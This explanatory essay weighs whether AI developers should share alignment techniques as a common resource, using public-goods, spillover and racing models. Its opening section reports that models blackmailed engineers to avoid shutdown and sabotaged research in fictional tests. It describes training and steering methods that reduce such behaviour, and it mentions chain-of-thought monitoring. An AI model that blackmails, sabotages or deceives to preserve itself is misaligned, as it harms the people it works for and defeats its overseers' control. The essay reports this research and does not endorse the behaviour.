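# Should AI Developers Share Alignment Techniques as a Precompetitive Commons?

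## What sharing an alignment technique means

An alignment technique is a method for making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, or for checking that it does. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable or nearly the most capable AI models, invent many of these techniques themselves. Because they compete with one another, a developer that finds a way to make its models safer has to decide whether to share it with rivals. Treating alignment techniques as a precompetitive commons would mean making them available to every developer and competing on other things. The companies have some reason to decide soon. In September 2026, six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord under which they will meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House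 Accord*.

Suppose a developer discovers that a change to how it trains its model makes the model deceive people less often. The developer could publish the change, pass it to a few other companies, show it to a government, or tell nobody.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recently made a similar discovery. In 2025 it had reported that, in fictional dilemmas, models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team reduced such behaviour. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on traps that gave it an opening to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining similar traps only lowered the rate to 15%. The team then generated the example answers under extra instructions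 that pressed the model to think about its values, and removed those instructions before training on the answers. The assistant in these examples still declined the trap but tended to reason through why, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

These traps do not measure lying itself, so they match the imagined case only loosely. But Anthropic faced the same decision about whether to publish, and chose to do so.

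Changing the training examples is only one kind of alignment technique. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Evaluations are tests of how a model behaves, such as Anthropic's traps. Interpretability research studies the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, and sometimes alters them. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026), for instance, researchers found an internal pattern that separates honest from deceptive behaviour, and pushed the model towards the honest side whenever they predicted a deception. Of 216 runs that had ended in deception without the push, 121 became honest with it. Monitoring means watching a model at work, for example by having a second model read its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before it answers.

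Misuse safeguards are closely related to all these techniques. They stop people from using a model to cause harm, usually by filtering requests and answers, and they are even more necessary for a model that does exactly what its users ask.

### What a developer can hand over

A company that says it has shared a discovery like Anthropic's might mean it has shared the finding, the method, the code and data, or the know-how.

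The finding is just the result that examples explaining the reasons for good conduct work much better than examples that merely show it. A competitor could act on that one sentence without further help, if only by skipping the approach that stalled at 15%.

The method is the procedure, in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. Anthropic's work shows how hard it can be to judge how much detail is enough. The team's most efficient training set consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Building it took six steps. In the last, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. Training on the finished set reduced the misalignment rate from 22% to about 1%. Without the final rewrite, the rate fell only to 19%. A competitor who received a summary that omitted this step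 would probably conclude that the technique did not work.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) needed a working rule for what a description of a technique must include. They had AI agents invent training methods against ten common faults, such as lying under pressure. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper on its method. An automated checker then applied a standard that plenty of published research would fail. It compared the paper with the code and rejected the paper if it left out anything a reader would need to reproduce the run, such as the training objective, the construction of the data or an important setting.

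Releasing code and data lets another team run the original method instead of rebuilding it from a description and possibly getting it wrong. Chen and colleagues released both their code and their benchmarks, the standard tests on which they scored each method. Their main experiments are easy to repeat because each method trained a small, publicly available model for about half an hour on a single chip. The rules also forbade distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities, so nobody needs access to a secret, stronger model to repeat the work. Anthropic's recipe is harder for other teams to follow because Claude writes and rewrites the examples, so they need a capable model of their own. Kutasov and colleagues print several of the prompts they used to generate training text, omit one to save space, and include one randomly chosen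 sample conversation from the advice set.

The remaining part is know-how, the practical knowledge that a method needs but its published description lacks. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other organisations may find that "implementation details matter in ways we haven't documented", and that other companies' models may respond differently to the same training. Even a company that wanted to share everything couldn't pass on all of this knowledge, because its own staff don't know which of their habits matter.

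A company can share an alignment technique without sharing the model. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, lists findings, methods and models as separate things that a developer may share more or less widely. A company can publish a training recipe in full and keep its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, private.

### Who receives it

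The audience is a separate choice. Publication reaches everyone, including people the developer would rather not help.

A narrower option is to share only with a club of other developers. They can exchange methods directly or through an intermediary such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that several frontier developers use to share safety information. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists exchanging alignment methods as one of several possible forms of collaboration, along with joint testing, incident reports and pooled computing power. In Felstead's view, an intermediary suits high-level principles, joint policy statements and some exchange of information, while direct ties allow binding commitments and hands-on exchange of expertise. If that is right, the choice of channel partly determines what developers can share,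 since people pass on know-how mostly by working together.

A developer can also show a method in confidence to a government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Because the institute sells no models, it can use what it learns to check the developer's claims without any rival benefiting.

A developer can also keep a technique to itself, at least for a while. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research*, which draws partly on conversations with current and former employees, concludes that frontier developers keep at least some of their safety research internal. Its author suspects that lack of time to write up the work explains most of this. The essay also cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The field moves fast enough that a six-month delay can keep a method from the generation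 of models that needed it.

A company can mix these choices. It might announce a finding publicly, give the code to two partners, and keep the know-how to itself by never sending anyone to explain it.

### What kind of good a shared method is

Economists sort goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the owner can keep people out. Any number of companies can use a training recipe without leaving less for others. Whether anyone can keep others from using it depends on what its owner has done with it.

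A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. Anthropic's recipe became a public good when it was
published online. A company that has never published safety research can now use it to train its models, and Anthropic cannot charge for that use or take the recipe back. That company's benefit is a spillover, a gain from one firm's research that goes to firms that did not pay for it. A company that takes these gains and contributes nothing in return is free-riding.

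Members can also use a club good without depleting it, but they can exclude outsiders. If Anthropic had given the same recipe to four other companies under a confidentiality agreement, the recipe would be a club good, even though its text was the same. The five companies could require a newcomer to share some of its own research before getting access, which would give everyone a reason to contribute. Meanwhile, a developer outside the club would go on training models that blackmail people, and its customers would bear the consequences. Excluding outsiders also depends on members keeping the secret, which is harder when a finding fits in one sentence than when it takes ten thousand lines of code.

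*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), an early proposal, combines both forms. It describes an international safety research project that would publish its safety insights, while member states would jointly own, or license cheaply, any other inventions with commercial value. These commercial rights were meant to give countries a reason to join.

The same paper makes the much broader claim that AI safety is a public good. The good here is a world in which AI systems do little harm, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped pay for it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) considers whether that framework helps with advanced AI, using climate change, nuclear safety and global health as comparisons. A technique can be kept secret and still contribute to the broader good, because people who deal with the safer model benefit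 without learning how its maker trained it.

"Commons" is a looser word, meaning a resource that all members of a group may use, with whatever rules govern contributions to it. The group could be the whole world or five companies, so a commons may be open or closed. The textbook example is a shared pasture, which too many sheep will ruin. Training methods aren't depleted by use, so a commons of methods fails instead when everyone takes from it and too few contribute.

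A trade secret, at the opposite end, is information that has commercial value because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. Publication permanently destroys a trade secret, while a company that keeps quiet can still publish later. This asymmetry favours waiting whenever managers are unsure.

"Precompetitive" describes research that rivals do jointly or openly because they do not compete on its results. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international meeting of AI scientists, puts some safety research in this class. It says that certain advances offer "minimal competitive edge", and compares them with the aviation safety information and standards on which Boeing and Airbus collaborate. Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli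 and colleagues, 2026), is a little more guarded, calling research on managing AI's risks an area of mutual interest "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property".

That exception could be small, or it could cover most alignment techniques. Research is precompetitive only while companies don't compete on its results. If business customers start choosing the models that deceive least, a method for reducing deception becomes a selling point, whatever its inventors intended.

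### The main positions

Some people would share alignment techniques by default. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay mainly about rivalry between states, proposes that governments release their alignment code, training procedures and evaluations to everyone, and accept the small loss of lead time. *total research transparency would be nice* goes further, favoring openness in AI research generally and arguing that this would make alignment rules far easier to work out and enforce.

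The opposite view is that a safety method is a competitive asset like any other, and that the company that paid for it should be free to profit from it. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes the commercial reasons for keeping such methods private, which are reputation, more useful products and a head start when regulation tightens. Its author disapproves of the practice and calls it "safety hoarding".

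Others would decide by type of work. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) ask whether cooperation in each research area would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give the other side an opportunity to do harm. They find that shared protocols and methods for verifying claims about AI may be suitable for cooperation. The paper is about rival countries, but one could ask the same questions about rival companies.

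Finally, some would withhold work because of the effects publication could have beyond the circle of careful developers. One worry is capability spillover, which happens when work meant to make AI systems safer also makes them more capable. *Openness Norms in AGI Development* raises the possibility that capabilities would improve faster than safety if research groups shared everything, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that even joint safety research could spread technology with harmful uses. The other worry is that publication could help attackers. For this reason, *On closed-door AI safety research*, which otherwise favors as much openness as possible, supports withholding the details of successful attacks on highly capable models already in public use.

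## Why competing developers underinvest in shared safety research

Blomquist and colleagues argue that companies may spend too little on developing alignment techniques, because each pays the full cost of its own safety measures while much of the benefit goes to others. A small example with invented numbers shows how large the shortfall can get.

Suppose that four developers do safety research and that each one's findings are immediately available to all. Let G be the total amount of research, measured in units that cost 1 each. Each developer gains 3·ln(1+G), where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm rises more slowly as G grows, so each additional unit of research adds less than the one before.

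A self-interested developer keeps funding research as long as a little more would benefit it by more than the added cost. The added benefit per unit is 3/(1+G), the slope of the benefit curve, where G is the total research funded by all developers. This benefit starts at 3, above the cost of 1, and falls to 1 when G reaches 2. At that point all the developers stop funding research, regardless of who paid for the first two units.

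Together, the four developers gain 12/(1+G) from each extra unit, which stays above 1 until G reaches 11. So they would do best with 11 units, but acting alone they supply only 2.

All four would sign an agreement to close this gap. If they split the cost of 11 units evenly, each pays 2.75 and ends up 4.7 ahead, compared with 2.8 if they split the cost of two units. But each would do better still by letting the other three pay. If one developer dropped out and the rest carried on, G would fall from 11 to 8.25. The dropout's benefit from the research would fall from about 7.5 to 6.7, but it would save 2.75.

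Adding developers makes this worse. Ten developers with the same gains would still supply 2 units, while their joint optimum would rise to 29.

The public also benefits from safer models. If that benefit is as large as the four companies' combined benefit, the right amount of research is 23 units, and even a perfect agreement among the companies would produce less than half of that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this wider gap as a typical market failure. For instance, when someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers harm that the developer doesn't. Companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and it is unclear how well existing liability law can make them pay.

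### Doing the research and publishing it

In the example, all research is shared as soon as it exists. In practice, a company first decides whether to do the research and later whether to publish the result.

Once a technique is finished, the research money has already been spent, so it should not affect the decision whether to publish. A purely self-interested developer will publish if its gain from safer rivals exceeds the advantage it loses plus the cost of publishing.

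A company benefits from safer rivals partly because an industry shares a reputation. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) describes how the public and regulatory backlash to the 1979 Three Mile Island accident hurt the whole American nuclear power industry, and how plant owners realised that they were "hostages of each other". An accident with one company's AI model could likewise drive customers away from its competitors and lead to new regulation for the whole industry.

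Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing a technique would cut a rival's yearly chance of such an accident from 3% to 2%, and that the accident would cost the publishing company $2 billion. Publishing would then save the company an expected $20 million a year. The company should publish unless lost customers and the staff time spent writing up the work would cost it more than that.

The effort of publishing may often decide whether a company publishes, if the main obstacle really is finding time to write, even though it seems trivial beside the other two terms. It is also the easiest term to change, since a company could hire people to write up its results without changing how it competes.

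Underinvesting in safety research and withholding the results are separate problems. A company might spend heavily on safety research and publish none of it, or publish everything that a tiny team produces. A remedy for one problem can also worsen the other. Suppose a project costs 10, and its result is worth 12 to the developer if kept secret but only 8 if published. With no rule requiring publication, the developer would do the research and keep it secret. If a rule forced it to publish, it would drop the project. Rivals would be no better off, and the developer's own customers would lose a safer model.

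The economist Kenneth Arrow described the general form of this dilemma in 1962. Once knowledge exists, giving it away is efficient, because letting one more person use it costs nothing. But a company has less reason to do research if it expects to give away the results.

### When joint research raises spending

Rivals can get around the dilemma by planning their research together while still competing for customers. Whether this produces more research depends on how much of each rival's research would reach the others anyway.

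*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) presents the standard model. Two firms sell the same product. Each unit of a firm's own research lowers its production cost per item by 1, and each unit of its rival's research lowers it by β, the spillover rate, which is between 0 and 1. The firms first choose how much research to do, with each additional unit costing more than the last, and then how much to produce.

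If each firm chooses its research separately, it does

x = (a−A)(2−β) / [4.5bγ − (2−β)(1+β)].

If they choose research levels to maximise their combined profit, and still compete on sales, each does

x = (a−A)(1+β) / [4.5bγ − (1+β)(1+β)].

Here a−A is the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the initial production cost, b measures how fast the price falls as the firms sell more, and γ measures how expensive research is. The second formula differs from the first only in having 1+β in place of 2−β. Joint planning therefore raises research when 1+β is greater than 2−β, or when β is above 0.5, and lowers it when β is below 0.5.

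A firm's research affects its rival in two ways. It cuts the rival's costs through spillovers, and it makes the firm a tougher competitor. When spillovers are small, the second effect outweighs the first and research hurts the rival, so two firms that plan together agree to do less of it than they would separately. When spillovers are large, each firm's research helps the other on balance, so they agree to do more.

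With a−A set at 10 and bγ at 2, the formulas give these amounts of research per firm:

| Spillover (β) | Chosen separately | Chosen jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.63 | 1.59 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 3.13 |
| 1.0 | 1.43 | 4.00 |

In the model β is fixed, but developers partly control it for safety techniques, because publishing raises it. Suppose the firms start at β = 0.2 and a rule then makes them share everything, which raises β to 1. If they still plan separately, each cuts its research from 2.63 to 1.43. Even counting what each firm gets from its rival, its cost reduction falls slightly, from 3.16 to 2.86. If they share everything and also plan jointly, the cost reduction is 8. A commons that only required its members to publish could therefore reduce safety research, while one that also set how much each member contributes could greatly increase it.

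Safety research is more likely to exceed the spillover threshold when it is general. In an erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) point out that generic, precompetitive research usually spills over more than work on a specific application. By that reasoning, a general finding, such as Anthropic's discovery that training examples should explain the reasons for good conduct, would spill over more than a recipe tuned to one company's models. Trout expects large spillovers from exploratory safety research because economists find that ideas and algorithms leak more readily than other assets. The case is weaker for refinements to established methods such as RLHF. This reasoning is based on the nature of the work, and a measured β for alignment techniques would be much better evidence.

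The threshold of 0.5 also depends on how firms compete. Hinloopen and Vandekerckhove (2008) find that it is higher when firms set prices than when they choose quantities. The original model is about research that makes production cheaper, so it best fits safety research that saves the developer money, for instance by preventing accidents the developer would have to pay for. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin call their analysis "very partial", and economists have since looked at how real consortia such as SEMATECH, formed by American chipmakers, changed their members' spending.

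### Weakest links and best shots

The four-developer example added everyone's research together, but in 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two kinds of shared goods that don't depend on the total. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution decides the outcome. If every landowner on a low island builds one stretch of the sea wall, the water comes in over the lowest stretch. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution matters. If four laboratories look for a cure and one finds it, the work of the other three adds little.

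Inventing an alignment technique is mostly a best-shot problem, meaning that the outcome depends on the single most successful effort. Once one company has found a training method that stops models from blackmailing people, a second company that finds it independently has largely wasted its money. The second company's work still has some value, because a method may work differently on another company's models and someone has to check.

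Making a safety technique available to everyone doesn't protect anyone from a developer that doesn't use it, and a single careless company may be able to do great damage. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race between developers under two assumptions about who can cause a disaster. An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of assumption matters for sharing.

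If any developer can cause a disaster, their chances of avoiding one multiply. Four developers that are each 90% likely to avoid causing a disaster have a 66% chance of all avoiding it. If one of them invents a technique that raises its own chance to 99% and keeps it secret, the overall chance rises to 72%. If it shares the technique and all four reach 99%, the overall chance is 96%. If instead only the developer that wins the race can cause a disaster, and all four are equally likely to win, the chance of avoiding one is 92% when the technique is kept secret and 99% when it is shared.

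Sharing adds 24 percentage points in the first world and 7 in the second. The first seems closer to the present, when several companies run models of similar ability and a serious accident could start with any of them. The second would describe a future in which one company pulled far ahead and its system determined what happened afterwards.

Weakest-link goods also change the incentives in a way that favours sharing. Suppose each of the four developers in the earlier example gains 3·ln(1+m), where m is the smallest contribution instead of the total. Each then has a reason to match the others up to 2 units, because falling short would reduce its own gain. Two units each is also the best outcome for the group. Developers no longer have an incentive to free-ride, but they still need to trust each other, since a developer that expects the others to do nothing will do nothing too.

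Now suppose that one of the four developers gains only half as much from safety. It stops at 0.5 units, and so do the other three, because they gain nothing from exceeding it. But if the three publish methods that halve its cost of being safe, it goes up to 2 units, the others follow, and each of the three ends up about 0.6 better off. This gain comes from safer rivals, the first term in the publication condition. Each of the three would therefore have a selfish reason to help the fourth, as long as its own cost of publishing was less than 0.6.

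### Racing

The argument so far leaves out speed. If being first is valuable, a developer that spends money and time on safety also falls behind its competitors.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled AI development in 2016 as a race between teams to build a powerful system. A team can go faster by taking fewer precautions, which lowers the other teams' chances of winning and gives them a reason to cut their precautions too. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield call the result a race to the bottom in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). The teams may finish in about the same order as if they had all been careful, but with more dangerous systems. A leader takes more risks when a competitor is close behind. Enmity between companies probably also increases the danger, because it makes losing to a particular rival worse.

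In a model by Jensen and colleagues, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance. The winner gets a prize if nobody causes a disaster, and a disaster harms everyone. The model also allows for a "safety tax", the extra cost of a safe system compared with an equally capable unsafe one.

Some of the results complicate the case for spreading techniques widely. If the safety tax is high, subsidies that bring a weaker developer level with the leader don't help, because two evenly matched developers skimp on safety to beat each other. A large enough subsidy to only one developer can make the probability of disaster arbitrarily small, because that developer can win easily and spend the rest of its computing power on safety.

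These subsidies pay for computing power, which a developer can use for performance as easily as for safety. Sharing an alignment technique helps safety more if the technique lowers the safety tax itself, because each developer then gives up less speed by being careful. A technique that mostly helps a laggard build a better product is more like the subsidies. Competition between governments can add to the pressure. Bengio and colleagues note that countries may hold back on safety measures if they think others are not adopting comparable ones.

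The pressure to race depends on the advantage of being first, which Askell and colleagues acknowledge may be small. A company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some business scholars think that latecomers often do better. The pharmaceutical industry also gives reason to doubt that racing leads companies to neglect safety. Drug companies gain from getting to market early, yet they don't generally compete by skipping safety work. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. AI developers face weaker pressure of this kind, though that could change faster than the technology's economics.

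### When rivals would cooperate

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe what it would take for companies to stop such a race. In their model, two developers each choose whether to cooperate by investing an acceptable amount in safety or defect by investing less. The same reasoning applies if developers cooperate by contributing techniques to a commons and defect by withholding them.

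Let a be what a developer gets if both cooperate, b if it cooperates and the other defects, c if it defects and the other cooperates, and d if both defect. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, then it should cooperate when

p·a + (1−p)·b > p·c + (1−p)·d.

Suppose two developers each decide whether to share their safety research. A developer's payoff is 4 if both share, 0 if only it shares, 5 if only its rival shares, and 1 if neither does. If p is the probability that the rival shares, sharing is worth 4p on average and withholding is worth 4p + 1, so the developer withholds whatever p is. If the payoff for withholding while the rival shares falls to 3, perhaps because the commons shuts out companies that don't contribute, the developer will share if p is above one half. If the payoff for sharing alone also rises to 0.5, it will share if p is above one third.

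The inequality yields five conditions that make cooperation more likely: high trust (a larger p), large gains from mutual cooperation (a), a small loss for a developer that cooperates alone (b), little gain from exploiting a cooperative rival (c), and a bad outcome for both from mutual defection (d).

A company can work on several of these at once by starting small. Askell and colleagues suggest that companies become more open a step at a time, so that they gain little by cheating at any one step. Two developers might first exchange a single evaluation, then a training method, and end the exchange if either stops contributing. The promise of future exchanges makes cheating less attractive than it would be in a single deal. Joint research can help in a similar way, because people who work together learn what the other company is doing. Its results can also make safety cheaper for both companies.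 Askell and colleagues acknowledge that such projects were rare in 2019, partly because companies find it hard to separate research results from their product plans and internal software.

It is harder to tell whether a company is sharing its techniques than whether it is keeping a promise to invest in safety. Outsiders can get some evidence of investment by asking how many people work on safety or by testing the finished model, but a company that withholds its best method looks just like a company that never had one. This makes it hard for other members of a commons to estimate p, the probability that a company will cooperate, and to know whether they should retaliate. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their model simplifies this by assuming both sides know exactly who has cooperated.

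### How much of the benefit a developer keeps

One objection to all these models is that companies do a great deal of safety research without any agreement, because they get much of the benefit themselves. A developer whose model misleads customers will lose some of them, and may face lawsuits and a damaged reputation.

If one developer in the four-developer example receives three quarters of the benefit, with the total unchanged, it gains 9·ln(1+G) and the other three gain ln(1+G) each. Acting alone, the large developer supplies 8 of the ideal 11 units, and the others contribute nothing but still benefit. Blomquist and colleagues, writing about states, call actors in this position a "privileged group", meaning they gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do.

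How much competition encourages safety research depends on the kind of failure. Trout argues that competition gives developers good reason to fix faults that customers meet often. A chatbot that invents company policies is a nuisance to the business that bought it, so a developer that stopped its models from making things up would win customers from its competitors. Safety research of this sort is hard to tell apart from ordinary product improvement. Competition does less to encourage research on rare catastrophes, because customers can't see that one model is slightly less likely than another to cause a disaster. A start-up that has to raise its revenue this year also gains little from research that might prevent an accident in five years. If the disaster is big enough, the company could not pay for the damage anyway.

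The distinction is persuasive, but the evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks is less so. Trout cites news reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model. Trout also cites OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on controlling superhuman AI. In a survey of machine-learning experts, 70% wanted safety research to be prioritized more or much more. When the question also mentioned problems such as biased decisions, the total was almost the same, but fewer people chose "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that the missing research is on catastrophes.

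None of this evidence measures what companies spend. Members of a disbanded team may continue the same work elsewhere in the company, and changing the wording of a survey question can shift answers for many reasons. A proper test of the claim would require each developer's safety budget, broken down by the type of failure it addresses. Anthropic's work on blackmail and sabotage by its models is some evidence against the claim, because few customers are likely to have complained about these behaviors and the company published its method.

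Even when a developer keeps most of the benefit of its safety research, that encourages it only to do the research, not to share it. If the benefit comes from sales to customers who prefer its safer model, the developer also has a strong reason not to publish.

### Insurance as a way to fund the research

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems, proposes requiring frontier developers to insure against neglected catastrophic risks. Ideally, they would all use one specialised insurer, which could be a mutual, owned by its customers.

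Such an insurer would pay for accidents at all the companies it covers, so a technique that makes all of them safer would save it money at each one. In the four-developer example, it would weigh the cost of another unit of research against 12/(1+G) instead of 3/(1+G), and would pay for 11 units. It also wouldn't care which of its customers won the race. Because safety research costs about the same however many companies use it, one buyer for the whole industry would get more from each project than four separate buyers would. A law that required developers to join a mutual would in effect require them to join a shared research venture.

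Car insurance offers a precedent for shared safety research. American car insurers fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. A carmaker gains little from headlights that don't dazzle oncoming drivers, because most of those drivers are in other companies' cars, but insurers pay for accidents in all those cars. Trout admits that insurers seldom cooperate like this.

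The insurer would also reach 11 units only if it bore all the losses that the developers would otherwise suffer. Real policies have limits, and losses from a catastrophe could far exceed them. The insurer also wouldn't pay for speculative work on entirely new ways of building AI, because that work wouldn't make the products it already covers safer. Trout expects it to favour research on controlling untrustworthy AI agents, testing for dangerous capabilities, and possibly interpretability.

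Developers are unlikely to set up such an insurer unless the law requires it. The insurer would have good reason to share its techniques with every company it covered, but much less reason to share them with a developer abroad whose accidents it would not have to pay for.

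## The case for treating safety methods as a competitive asset

The case for exclusivity starts from Arrow's dilemma, in which a company has more reason to invest in a safety method if it can profit from the method before competitors can use it.

The most obvious way for a developer to profit from safety methods is to make products that customers prefer. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files wants one that follows instructions and doesn't hide its mistakes. A developer with a better way to train such an agent can charge more, or win customers at the same price. RLHF, an alignment technique, helped make chatbots good enough to sell.

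This advantage could grow as models become more alike. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the leading models as nearly indistinguishable. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text with AI has fallen 97% since the end of 2024. If competitors offer similar abilities at falling prices, trustworthiness is one of the few things developers can still charge extra for.

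The developer wouldn't need to keep its method secret for long. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. At that pace, a six-month lead could cover much of the time a model brings in revenue.

A lead could be worth even more when regulation tightens. Suppose a new law banned the sale of agents that sabotage their users' work in more than 1% of tests. A developer whose training method already produced agents that met that standard could keep selling them while its competitors looked for a method of their own.

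Safer models also save their developer money. When Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, it told investors that people could sue it over harm from its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also warned that it might discover what a model can do only after release, and then have to withdraw or retrain it at significant expense, as The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports. Companies routinely list every conceivable risk in such filings, so the warnings are weak evidence of how much these costs influence Anthropic's spending.

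These savings give developers a reason to invent safety methods, but not to keep them secret. A developer whose model doesn't sabotage customers avoids the lawsuits whether or not its competitors avoid them too. Secrecy helps mainly when publishing a fix means describing the fault. Anthropic got a lot of hostile press for reporting that Claude would blackmail people in tests, even though other companies' models did the same.

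Reputation and recruitment mostly favour openness. Reputation clearly matters to investors, since *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company listed the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to its business. A company can't get credit for research that nobody has heard of, and many researchers want to publish. It can still keep some of the advantage by announcing a finding and withholding the method. The commercial case for secrecy therefore depends mainly on customers and regulation.

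### A model of who pays for safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much safety training a company would do for profit alone. Tsoy considers one provider that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to run customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

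The provider first chooses how much safety training to do, and then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm can add safety training on its own data before deciding how much to sell. A firm's cost per sale is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here k is the number of safety examples the firm adds, and n is the number from the provider, including an allowance for the safety of the untrained model. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's examples because they are less relevant to the firm's task. The parameter β measures how quickly more examples reduce accidents, b is the cost of imperfect training, and a is the cost that remains even with perfect training.

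Tsoy assumes that the firms are identical, that accidents cost them money but don't directly cost the provider any, and that safety training never makes the model less useful. The AI model also has to be a modest improvement, so that a firm without it could stay in business.

Competing firms generally do more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer model lowers a firm's costs, which lets it take sales from its competitors. Those sales are a gain for the firm but not for the industry. The benefit a firm sees in lowering its costs exceeds the benefit to the whole industry by a factor of

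(2 + γ(m−2)) / (2 − γ),

where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, is how similar their products are. With ten firms, γ at 0.5 and β at 1, the factor is 4. The amount of safety training rises with the square root of the factor in this case, so the firms end up with twice as much as the industry would choose.

That is also about 3% more than the amount that maximises market welfare, which Tsoy defines as profits plus what consumers gain from their purchases. It leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. Counting that harm can raise or lower the best amount, because safer models make production cheaper, and firms that sell more have more chances to cause accidents.

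The provider has the opposite problem. It pays for all of its safety training but gets only part of the benefit back in fees. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the provider charges subscriptions that capture half of each firm's gain. As long as the firms are also training, the provider does only about a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. It does even less if it charges by the amount of text processed.

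When the provider underinvests in safety, the firms make up the shortfall, so their chatbots are just as safe. But each firm pays separately for work that the provider could have done once for everyone. Together the firms would pay the provider to do more, but each negotiates its own fee and doesn't have to pay for the benefit to the others. If there are enough firms, the provider earns so much from safety that it does all the training itself. Any underinvestment by the provider then makes the finished models less safe.

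Tsoy finds that shifting some of the firms' existing liability to the provider would change only the fees, because the provider would pass on the cost. A minimum safety standard would never reduce investment, but an overly strict one could drive the provider out of the market. A subsidy for the provider could help with the shortfall.

Tsoy's bargaining model does not cover developers sharing methods with each other, but it suggests why they might refuse. A customer pays extra for a safer model only if it can't get an equally safe one elsewhere. If a provider published its method and other developers used it, every customer could threaten to switch, and the provider could no longer charge for the improvement. This is a good argument for keeping the method exclusive when the method is the main expense, but a much weaker one when the main expense is training data, which a developer can keep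 to itself while publishing the method.

The whole model is theoretical, and it covers only everyday failures such as toxic answers and bad advice. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders argue that AI companies should compete on safety, in what they call a "race to the top". They say that if one company shows it can be safe and still succeed commercially, regulators will expect the same of others, researchers will want to work for it and some customers may prefer it. Its competitors will then have to match its practices.

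In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei used interpretability as an example. Anthropic had worked on it for years without any commercial use and published its results. The work attracted recruits, and other companies started interpretability teams too. Amodei acknowledged that this took away a competitive advantage, but thought it was good for the industry and that Anthropic would have to come up with something new.

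The race-to-the-top argument relies on imitation, and competitors can't imitate a training method they have never seen. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore want Anthropic to publish its safety methods, even if it keeps its model weights private. The exception would be a method so profitable that Anthropic needed exclusive use of it to stay at the frontier.

It is hard to tell how much imitation Anthropic has caused. In 2023 it published a policy on the safeguards it would need before training more capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within a year. But Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that companies facing the same regulatory pressure might have converged anyway. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, found some support for this explanation. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies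 on safety, observes that five of them published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

Imitation also has to reach every developer. *Don't rely on a race to the top* accepts that competition can make companies safer, but distinguishes this from ensuring that no company acts unsafely. If any one developer can cause a disaster, imitation among the three most careful ones does little to prevent it.

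### What buyers can see

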